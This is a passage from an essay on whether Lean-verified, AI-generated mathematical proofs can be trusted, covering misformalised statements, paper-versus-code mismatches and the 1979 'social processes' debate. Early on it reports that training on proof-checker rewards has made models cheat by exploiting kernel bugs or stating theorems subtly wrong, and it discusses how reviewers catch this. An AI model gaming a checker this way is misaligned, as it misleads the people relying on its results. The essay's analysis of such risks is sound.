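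- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong.

The programmer betting on this outcome has worked on formal methods and computer security. He expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because a proof checker gives a clear reward, and he notes that this kind of training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He also thinks nobody can guarantee the security of a complex system. Attackers have exploited the physics of memory chips, which no proof about the software would cover.

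His opponent writes and reviews the kind of special code that the Collatz "disproof" relied on. He agrees that people will find more bugs and that some model will probably cheat, but he doubts that the trick would go unnoticed through two days of expert review. Lean can export a suspicious proof as plain data, which people can inspect without running any of the prover's code. They can also view the proof in many other forms, and one designed to fool the kernel tends to look wrong in some of them. For example, if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Code that tampers with Lean also has to use a fairly small number of recognisable commands, which a text search can often find.

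The size of the proof matters to both arguments. Experts can inspect a short file thoroughly, but the second programmer admits that he worries about a small exploit hidden among millions of lines. The Collatz case doesn't show whether people would catch such an exploit, because that proof was easy to recognise as a cheat once people examined it.

con-leche and con-ron improve his chances, since a trick that works on the official kernel now has to get past them as well. But the bet also covers proofs whose statement is subtly wrong. Such a proof needs no bug at all, and every checker, verified or not, would be right to accept it.

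## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A wrong formal statement can look perfectly ordinary. In November, Buzzard gave an example on Xena that is equivalent to this one:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → ¬ (a^n + b^n = c^n)
```

The Lean statement appears to say that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. But `ℕ`, Lean's natural numbers, includes 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. The repair is to add the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are greater than 0.

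This is a misformalisation, a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author or reader takes it to mean. It would do little harm because it is false and so can't be proved, but a true misformalisation is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair Buzzard's version by adding the assumption that $c$ is smaller than $a$. This removes the counterexample with three zeros, but it also makes the theorem trivial, because $a^n$ alone is now larger than $c^n$. The kernel would accept a two-line proof, and the theorem would still be labelled Fermat's Last Theorem in the file.

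### Theorems about nothing

A vacuous theorem is an extreme case, because its assumptions can never all hold. Here is an invented one, with the proof left out:

```lean
theorem looks_deep (n a b : ℕ) (h₁ : n % 4 = 3) (h₂ : n = a^2 + b^2) :
    n.Prime := sorry
```

In words, if $n$ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and $n$ is a sum of two squares, then $n$ is prime. This resembles a real theorem of Fermat's, that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves remainder 1. But the proof has nothing to do with primes:

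1. The square of an even number $2k$ is $4k^2$, which leaves remainder 0.
2. The square of an odd number $2k+1$ is $4k^2+4k+1$, which leaves remainder 1.
3. A sum of two squares therefore leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2, but never 3.
4. The two assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows, including that $n$ is prime.

The same steps prove that $n$ is not prime, or that $n = 5$. A loop that tested this conjecture on the first million numbers would find no counterexample, because no number among them meets both assumptions.

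The contradiction can also be outside the theorem. One worry in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, was that someone could put inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, where a reader may not look.

Not every vacuous theorem is a mistake. In 1983 Roger Heath-Brown proved that if Landau–Siegel zeros exist, there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Now that OpenAI's model has proved that these zeros don't exist, Heath-Brown's theorem is still true, but we can't use it to conclude anything about primes.

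### How far the definitions reach

A formal statement includes every definition that the theorem uses, so there can be much more to check than the theorem itself. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, which many people have checked in Mathlib. According to Xena, the file that contains the statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

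He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so the proof is good evidence that the list leaves none out. If a faulty definition omitted the largest sporadic group, for example, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But the theorem would still be true if a faulty definition put something extra on the list, and it would be trivial if the list contained every finite group. Ruling out extra entries also requires a proof that everything on the list is a finite simple group.

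An open conjecture has no proof to provide such evidence. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, written for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, relies on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. One reason is that Mathlib doesn't yet define the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller shape the class it represents. Checking all the code at one line a minute would take about four working weeks.

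### When the paper and the Lean code differ

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish between the proposition in the Lean code, the theorem in the paper and the advertised achievement. Lean checks only the proof of the proposition in the code.

In OpenAI's October release, the Lean code often proves less than the paper. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard reported that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. If each of the 290 results is a separate paper, Lean has checked the main theorem of about 35% of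 the papers, not the 42% reported in October.

One of the 38 papers claims to prove, in full generality, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The theorem proved in Lean is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary "already an impressive achievement", but a reader who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof would think the whole conjecture had been proved in Lean.

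Other omissions matter less. One of OpenAI's results is a counterexample to Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture, which says that in algebras built from groups, $ab = 1$ implies $ba = 1$, as it does for square matrices. A known theorem implies that the group in the counterexample is non-sofic, which means roughly that finite permutations cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the Lean statement leaves this consequence out. A reader who accepts the known theorem can derive it from the counterexample.

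OpenAI's 4 December release on four-dimensional spheres also shows the difference. An exotic sphere is a space that matches the standard sphere continuously but not smoothly. Some of OpenAI's six papers claim that infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean theorem is only that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, which requires just one exotic sphere. The formal proof also uses a different method from the lead paper. OpenAI states in its release note that the larger claims are outside the Lean theorem, so readers know which results still need a referee.

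*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) goes further, with a table of the statements Lean has checked, each marked "as stated" or as changed. For example, one formal definition requires every point of a graph to have at least 7 links, whereas the paper requires only 5. The paper explains that this makes no difference, because every point in the graphs it uses has at least 7. Every paper with a formal proof should have a table like this, since the people who wrote the formal statements can make one far more easily than a reader can.

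*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich found mismatches between papers and their formal code in work from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases the code used a different method from the paper, and in others it misstated the main theorem. The group then built HumanLean, a system for writing formal proofs that people can read, and used it on nine papers. Human reviewers found no mismatches in these.

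Nine papers are too few to show that HumanLean is better. If 13% of its results were mismatched, as in Buzzard's count, there would still be a 28% chance of finding none in nine. De Moura told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious, but doubted that another AI tool would solve the problem. He is less concerned when the code proves the same theorem by a different argument from the paper's, since Lean has checked that argument. This seems right for readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but not for those who also want to rely on the paper.

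### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

People can also disagree about whether there is a mismatch. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups often have the same one. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for ICC groups with a strong rigidity property called property (T). A group is ICC if every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of such groups that all have the same algebra, and later formalised the argument in Lean.

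In September, the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of a paper by Nielsen, who called the disproof invalid. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and reported "two independent paths to failure". He formalised both obstructions in Lean, with no `sorry`, and concluded that the conjecture remains open.

Lean accepting both files doesn't settle this. If Nielsen's formal theorems contradicted OpenAI's, together they would prove `False`, and he would have found a fault in Lean itself. Otherwise, the theorems are compatible, and at least one side is wrong about what its theorems mean. Nielsen can be right about OpenAI's result only if a definition in OpenAI's statement, such as that of property (T), is wrong.

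Other work makes his conclusion very hard to accept. Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) gives a separate counterexample, and a paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another explicit pair, so Connes's conjecture would be false even if OpenAI's construction had a flaw. Zhou's paper also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), and MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, uses OpenAI's infinite family to answer a further question about such groups.

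The counterexamples may not be completely independent. Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and both OpenAI's construction and the one on Anthropic's website use the "carry" from adding numbers digit by digit. Zhou's paper gives only one pair of groups, so it does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki found one review of OpenAI's argument, and it was favourable. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, lists a formalisation of Zhou's counterexample, but that formalisation assumes some of the results it needs.

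### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

Even when the formal statement is correct, the formal proof may not follow the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) study this problem in autoformalisation, where AI translates written mathematics into a proof assistant's language. They distinguish two tasks. In the first, the AI is given a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it must preserve the meaning of the whole text, including the argument.

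Their first example is the true statement that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which relies on the factorisation

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2.$$

The written proof factorises $p(x)$ incorrectly. At $x = 0$, $p(x)$ is 1 but the proof's factorisation gives −1. When asked for this proof in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Someone who took the Lean code as a check of the written proof would conclude that the wrong factorisation was right.

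An AI that keeps revising its translation of a written proof until Lean accepts it will tend to correct any wrong step, because Lean will never accept one. The resulting formal proof helps establish whether the theorem is true, but the written proof still contains the mistake. If a loop then trains on the written proof because a formal proof came with it, the model learns the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. In Lemma 8.6, the paper studies a function $F$ of two variables that repeats in both directions. It undoes a derivative $N$, taken in a fixed slanted direction, and bounds the result in terms of the derivatives of $F$. Write $\|F\|_r$ for the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ takes. The two versions are:

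$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

The paper's bound needs four extra derivatives and Lean's needs five, so the paper claims slightly more.

To see where the four comes from, one can write $F$ as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $k$, which is a pair of whole numbers:

1. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the size of the wave with frequency $k$ is at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$.
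2. Undoing $N$ can enlarge the wave by a factor of about $1+|k|$.
3. Taking $m$ derivatives enlarges it by at most about $(1+|k|)^m$.
4. This leaves at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-3}$.

The number of frequencies at distance about $r$ from zero grows like $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = 1/r^2$ over all $r$. This sum is finite, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs one more derivative.

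This difference doesn't affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof of that theorem uses the weaker bound. The paper's lemma also seems correct, but Lean has not checked it. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate for the pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs a referee.

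### What their impossibility theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This would be true even of an AI that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. Their argument uses a textbook that contains a list of polynomials, $p_0, p_1, p_2$ and so on, and says the following about one of them, $p_e$:

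1. Let $n_e$ be the smallest natural number $n$ for which $p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers.
2. Let $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$.
3. Then, obviously, $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The algebra is trivial, but the text assumes that $n_e$ exists. If $n_e$ doesn't exist, step 3 has no meaning for a translator to preserve. Bastounis and colleagues show that when $k$ is at least 9, no program can determine for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists, even if it is given the answers to the halting problem.

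Lean's acceptance does not reveal the problem either. For example, if $p_e = x_1 + x_2 - n$, every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. But the Lean function `sInf`, which finds the least element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses it will set $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, and Lean will accept the claim that $(1+1)^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$.

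This is a convincing warning about default values, but the theorem has little bearing on whether a particular translation is faithful. It shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every text. Similarly, no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops, yet people often prove that a particular program does. For $x_1 + x_2 - n$, one line was enough to show that $n_e$ doesn't exist. A translator can also make the existence of $n_e$ an explicit assumption, or use Lean's `Nat.find`, which returns the least number with a given property only if it receives a proof that such a number exists. It can also decline to translate, as Bastounis and colleagues say it sometimes must.

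The errors found in practice are more worrying than the theorem. Meta's AI-written formalisation of 26 textbooks contains 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who found faults in them. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

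### When nobody else wrote the question

In all of these cases, people could compare the Lean code with something outside it, such as a textbook, a paper or a famous conjecture. When a loop poses its own conjectures, there may be nothing to compare the code with.

Suppose a conjecturer is exploring differences between natural numbers and writes:

```lean
theorem differences (a b : ℕ) : (a - b) * (b - a) = 0 := sorry
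```

The statement $(a-b)(b-a) = 0$ is false in ordinary arithmetic, since $(5-3)(3-5) = -4$. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so one of the two differences is always 0 and the theorem is true. The prover soon finds a proof, and the model then adds an English description saying that a difference multiplied by its reverse is always zero. That description is false even though the proof is valid, and no earlier text shows that the conjecturer meant ordinary subtraction.

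Later proofs in Lean can use this theorem safely, because the kernel applies it only to Lean's subtraction. The error causes trouble when someone relies on the English description or the model trains on it.

One could avoid the problem by treating the formal statement as the conjecture. Kasaura and colleagues came close to this, since their conjecturer wrote in Lean about three kinds of set that the researchers had defined. But a system that also invents its own definitions can make a mistake that affects many theorems. Suppose it defines a "balanced" network but makes a slip, so that only networks with no links fit the definition. It could then prove a hundred theorems about balanced networks, all true but nearly empty. The error would be self-confirming, because each new theorem would make the definition look more fruitful and later rounds would build on it. This differs from the long,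 artificial problems that some conjecturers learn to write, because here the system has misunderstood its own subject.

In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow argued that a formal proof of a famous conjecture is much easier to assess than a formal version of some "random" lemma in a preprint. Even a well-meaning author may not be able to assure a referee that the lemma's formal statement matches the one in the preprint. A machine's own conjecture is even harder to assess, because there may be no preprint to compare it with.

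The Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it, and almost a year before the proof, Elliot Glazer said in the same discussion that people had thoroughly scrutinised that statement. This left much less to argue about when the proof appeared. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the next day, although hardly anyone can read it.

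### Testing a formal statement

Checks can still find misstatements when no outside text exists. A loop can run some of these checks automatically, but every check misses some kinds of error.

The check that takes the least effort is to have the prover try to prove the negation. This would expose Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because three zeros and $n = 3$ are a counterexample. But it can't expose the theorem about sums of two squares or the one about differences, since both are true. Failing to find a proof of the negation is only weak evidence that the statement is right.

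To catch vacuous theorems, a loop should accept a theorem only after finding an object that satisfies all the assumptions and proving in Lean that it does. If it finds no such object, it can try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, which takes only a few lines for the sums of two squares. Sometimes both attempts will fail. Mathematicians have proved theorems about odd perfect numbers for centuries without knowing whether any exist. The object should also be typical. A network with a single point and no links would satisfy the faulty definition of "balanced", so it would show only that the theorems are not strictly vacuous.

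Another test is to prove facts that ought to follow from the definitions. For example, subtracting $b$ from $a$ and then adding $b$ should give $a$. In Lean's natural numbers this fails, because $3 - 5 + 5 = 5$, and the failure would show the conjecturer that `-` doesn't mean ordinary subtraction. In the dispute about Connes's conjecture, one could test the definition of property (T) in OpenAI's code by proving in Lean that the integers under addition don't have the property and that the group of 3×3 integer matrices with determinant 1, a standard example, does. A definition that passed both tests could still be wrong, but it would be free of the crudest errors. Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's discussion that it can take fewer such facts to trust a definition than to make it convenient for proving significant results. A loop could therefore run this test before it attempts any hard theorem.

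This test works best for familiar concepts. For a new concept, the test has to use consequences that the conjecturer predicts, so the conjecturer should record its predictions before it receives the prover's results.

One can also have two people or unrelated models formalise the same idea separately and then compare the results, though somebody has to write the idea down in words first. It is better to compare definitions than to ask Lean for a proof that the two statements are equivalent, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Once the prover has proved both Fermat's Last Theorem and $1 + 1 = 2$, for example, it can easily prove that they are equivalent. A proof that two versions of property (T) pick out exactly the same groups is much stronger evidence that the versions agree, because it has to work for every group. Still, two authors who both forget that `ℕ` includes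 0 will write the same false statement, and copies of one model are especially likely to do so.

Translating the formal statement back into prose can expose a dropped case or an extra assumption, particularly if the translator hasn't seen the original. For Lech's conjecture, a translation of the Lean theorem would have described a corollary, which a reader could have seen was narrower than the paper's claim. But as Bastounis and colleagues point out, somebody has to check the translation. A model that treats `-` as ordinary subtraction when formalizing a statement will probably do the same when translating it back, so the two descriptions will agree despite the error.

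Finally, an expert can read the statement. Buzzard says that comparing it with the paper is usually easy for someone who knows Lean, and that any competent mathematician with that knowledge would notice the condition missing from his version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts can bring knowledge that the model lacks, but they also make mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an early review that reported an error in one of OpenAI's August papers, on quantum information. Software extracting text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew it because the paper's formula was different.

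There are also too few experts to check many of these proofs, Vechev told Cole. The most practical remedy is to give them less to read. A loop can be limited to definitions already in Mathlib, or it can submit each new definition for review before using it in a proof. Rute suggests that people agree on the target in advance by preparing "challenge files", like the trusted files that Comparator uses. For a machine's own conjecture, the file should also contain an explanation in words, written before the prover starts. An expert could then check a few dozen lines against that explanation, and the model could not later change the explanation to fit what it had proved.

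## Whether a proof that no person has understood should count

Suppose experts have approved a formal statement and several checkers have accepted its proof, but the proof is millions of lines long, so nobody has read it. Computer scientists argued about whether to believe such results long before any existed. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) made the best-known case against believing them.

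Their target was program verification, the use of formal proof to show that a program meets its specification, but much of the argument is about mathematics:

1. A proof does not settle whether a theorem is true, because mathematicians sometimes publish and accept wrong proofs.
2. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through what they do with it. They explain it to each other, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work.
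3. They do this only if the theorem and its proof are simple or interesting enough to hold their attention.
4. A formal verification is so long and dull that nobody reads it or does any of these things with it.
5. It therefore can't earn the confidence that a theorem earns. People can only believe it blindly or not at all.

This is largely right as a description of mathematics. Besides Kempe's false proof, De Millo and colleagues mention Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, which had more than fifty known proofs by 1979, each adding to people's confidence in it. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Others then reworked it in more familiar terms and found new uses, and it became routine in graduate courses.

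But the conclusion also depends on there being no other good way to gain confidence, which is doubtful. Nobody reads the steps when a computer multiplies two 50-digit numbers, yet people rely on the answer because so many of them have used and tested multiplication programs. People can come to trust a kernel in the same way. They read its code, use it for unrelated work and try to break it, and this scrutiny gives them reason to trust the proofs it checks, even if nobody reads those proofs.

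One of the 1979 paper's own examples shows how badly the social process can work. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then got the same answer as the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. For the time being, two proofs against one had decided the matter. A proof assistant would have rejected at least one of the original proofs.

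### Replies from the defenders of verification

Six months later, the same journal printed a set of letters. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election should not decide which. He compared a program without an argument for its correctness to a conjecture. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credited the 1979 paper with some excellent observations but complained that it had compared a reasonable form of engineering with the most naive form of verification.

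W. D. Maurer's letter answered the paper point by point. Maurer compared a verifier to a compiler, which people trust without reading the machine code it produces. He also noted that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. Wrong specifications correspond to the problem of misformalisation, and Maurer thought that they caused more of the bugs in practice.

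De Millo and colleagues replied that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. That was a fair challenge in 1979, but such evidence now exists for mathematics. For example, formalisation exposed a gap in Scholze's proof and a false argument in Roby's 1965 paper.

They also misjudged what would be feasible. They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even starting from elementary analysis, and called fully automatic verification "out of the question". They were right that formal proofs would be enormous. At 35 lines to a page, the figure Maurer used, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fill about 370,000 pages. But this size has not prevented people from producing or checking such proofs.

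Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, point out that a formal proof can cite theorems the system has already checked, so the checker never has to expand it down to the axioms. They accept that proof has a social side, but expect formal verification to support collaboration instead of replacing it.

They also warn against rejecting a proof for being ugly, because some short theorems have no short proof. No program can calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program could determine whether any statement of arithmetic has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. People who accepted only proofs they could understand might have to give up some theorems for good.

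In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected to program verification on different grounds. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but a running program is a physical process that can fail for physical reasons. He thought verification failed for this reason, not for lack of a social process. The problem is serious for software that flies a plane but less so for a theorem, because the computer only has to run the checker correctly once, and anyone who doubts that it did can repeat the run on different hardware.

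### What mathematicians want from a proof

None of these replies deals with the other reasons for reading proofs. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described one in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which follows the history of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If a solid has $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces, the formula is

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Over many decades, mathematicians responded to such cases by looking for the step in the proof that failed and revising what they meant by a polyhedron. Lakatos thought proofs improve mathematics in this way, by showing which assumptions a result depends on and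 so helping people find better concepts.

A computer can do a little of this with a proof that nobody has read. For example, it can delete an assumption from a formal theorem and check whether the proof still compiles. But it takes some understanding of the subject to see that the hollow cube and the picture frame call for a new concept, and to work out which one.

In 1993, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried about the opposite problem, ideas that people understood but had not fully proved. Their examples included William Thurston's geometrization theorem, which gives a large class of three-dimensional spaces a standard geometry. Jaffe and Quinn feared that a great insight with an incomplete proof could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because others can't safely build on the result but get little credit for completing the proof.

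Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He also described how complete proofs can hold back progress in a field. Early in his career, he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, partly because his papers were hard to learn from. He therefore put more effort into explaining his later work.

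In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and use. The two usually came together in the past, since nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping its main ideas, but AI has separated them. De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations "secures certainty", but call the result an answer and not yet a solution.

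This is partly a choice of words, because anyone who calls it a solution can still agree that more work is needed. But it does correct the idea that nothing is left to do once Lean accepts a proof. It also departs from De Millo and colleagues on the point they insisted on most, that a verification cannot justify belief at all.

### How written proofs relate to formal ones

Some philosophers think a written proof is correct because a formal proof corresponds to it. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes a classic version of this view from the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who called a proof rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, as a formal deduction from the axioms of set theory. Jody Azzouni similarly argued that a written proof indicates a formal one, even though nobody normally produces the formal proof. This would help explain why mathematicians agree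 so well about which proofs are correct.

One objection is that turning a written proof into a formal one often takes creative work, so the written proof may not indicate any particular formal proof. AI translation strengthens this objection. When Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof with a wrong factorisation, it returned a valid Lean proof with the right one, so a formal proof existed that the written proof had not indicated.

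If correctness depends on formal proofs, which are long and can fail because of one bad step, how can people who write proofs in prose be right so often? In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) attributes this to features of mathematical practice that help people reason reliably. Even if that is right about people, it may not apply to models. A language model can learn what a careful proof looks like without having been careful, so a well-organised argument is weaker evidence of correctness when a model wrote it.

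Silvia De Toffoli holds that proofs must be shareable, meaning that other mathematicians can follow and use them. But people can share a mistake just as easily. Kempe's mistaken argument was clear enough to convince experts for 11 years. De Toffoli and Duede avoid this problem by requiring a genuine proof to be logically correct as well as intelligible.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go furthest in separating the two requirements. They argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to play its proper roles in mathematics. Kempe's flawed paper illustrates this, because Heawood used part of its argument to prove that five colours are enough. But Weatherall and Wolfson say they are not mainly concerned with whether a flawed proof can justify belief in its conclusion, so their argument gives no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked.

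### The same argument in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, repeated its argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI's October release. They object that nobody has properly checked the definitions behind the formal proofs, that nobody can ever finish checking the checker, and that an unreadable proof is useless. They conclude that a proof people can't read "fails to function as a proof at all".

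**Who checks the definitions?** The evidence for this objection is strong. OpenAI's release had many mismatches between papers and their Lean code, and every checker will accept a valid proof of a true statement, even if the statement doesn't mean what the paper says. DeMillo and Lipton also mention *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of the dispute by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. They say it describes machine-verified proofs that rested on inconsistent axioms, with nearly catastrophic results.

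They take the point too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on interesting theorems because the definitions will need so much revision. Lean has accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. Checking a statement is also usually easier than checking its proof, as the nine-line formal statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis shows.

DeMillo and Lipton also use Euler's formula as an example of definitions going wrong, but a proof assistant would probably have helped there. If the formal definition of a polyhedron had included solids shaped like a picture frame, no proof of the formula would have passed. The failure would have drawn attention to the missing assumption, though mathematicians would still have had to choose a better definition.

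DeMillo and Lipton ask who checks the proof checker, drawing on a lecture that the programmer Ken Thompson published in 1984. Thompson showed that someone can alter a compiler so that it adds a backdoor to other programs and passes the alteration on to new copies of itself, without leaving any trace in the source code. Similarly, a person who reads all of Lean's source code still has to trust the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

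This argument is correct, and no further layer of checking can remove the need for trust. But some checks deserve much more trust than others. Suppose a formal check depends on five components, each with a one in 10,000 chance of letting a given false proof through. The chance that at least one does is about one in 2,000. In Grayzel's test, about one in seven of the written proofs that three AI judges all accepted had failed human grading. The figure for the formal check is invented and the two rates measure different things, but even a rough comparison shows why the choice of check matters.

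DeMillo and Lipton's evidence is weaker than they suggest. They blame shared blind spots for the failure of both Lean's kernel and nanoda in the Collatz case, but the two programs failed because of unrelated bugs. They cite the three papers OpenAI withdrew as proof that the automated process is fragile, but none of them had a Lean version. And they list the model's hidden reasoning among the things a reader must trust, but a reader needs to trust the model only if it also wrote the formal statement and nobody has checked that statement.

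DeMillo and Lipton see a Lean verdict as a single bit of information, verified or not verified. A good proof also gives people techniques they can use on other problems.

That is a serious loss of value, but it doesn't make the theorem any less likely to be true. Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be very valuable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed an assumption from many earlier results, and nobody had to understand the proof to benefit. An unreadable proof can also lead to readable ones, as when mathematicians found shorter proofs after OpenAI's model ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros.

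### Reliability and authority

Whether an unread proof is good enough depends partly on what people want from mathematics. Hales puts reliability first, because science and civilisation depend on it. His experience with the Kepler conjecture supports this view, since the social process that De Millo and colleagues describe could not certify his proof, and a formal proof did.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that usefulness can't be separated from understanding so easily. In Cohn's experience, people outside mathematics rarely ask the question whose answer would help them most, and they need someone who understands the subject to find a better one. A reliable answer to the wrong question is of little use. This argument holds for many applications, but in others the question is already clear, such as whether a given algorithm can ever return a wrong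 result.

In November, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, published an essay on whether accepting a theorem because Lean has verified it is deference. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) explains that Friedman believes the claims Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". For him, knowing that a theorem is true requires studying it and trying to doubt it. His example is that a straight line can't cross a circle more than twice. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon becomes convinced that it's impossible, and a check mark from Lean doesn't provide that experience.

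Friedman is right about what the check mark leaves out, but mathematicians already rely on authority for most of what they know. Few who use the classification of finite simple groups have read its proof. Lean is unusual as an authority because anyone can rerun it or test it on proofs known to be false. Its result also doesn't depend on the author's reputation, whereas readers trusted Voevodsky's key lemma partly because he was famous.

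On Xena, Buzzard writes that Lean code carries an important signal, but he thinks people should ask four questions about AI-written code before relying on it. The first two are whether the formal statement matches the paper's and whether the code compiles. When he wrote this in November, nobody had systematically answered all four for the OpenAI release, though he had no reason to expect failures. Answering these questions doesn't require reading the proof, so there is a practical option besides the two that De Millo and colleagues offered, which were to believe a verification blindly or not at all.

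### Solutions that nobody has digested

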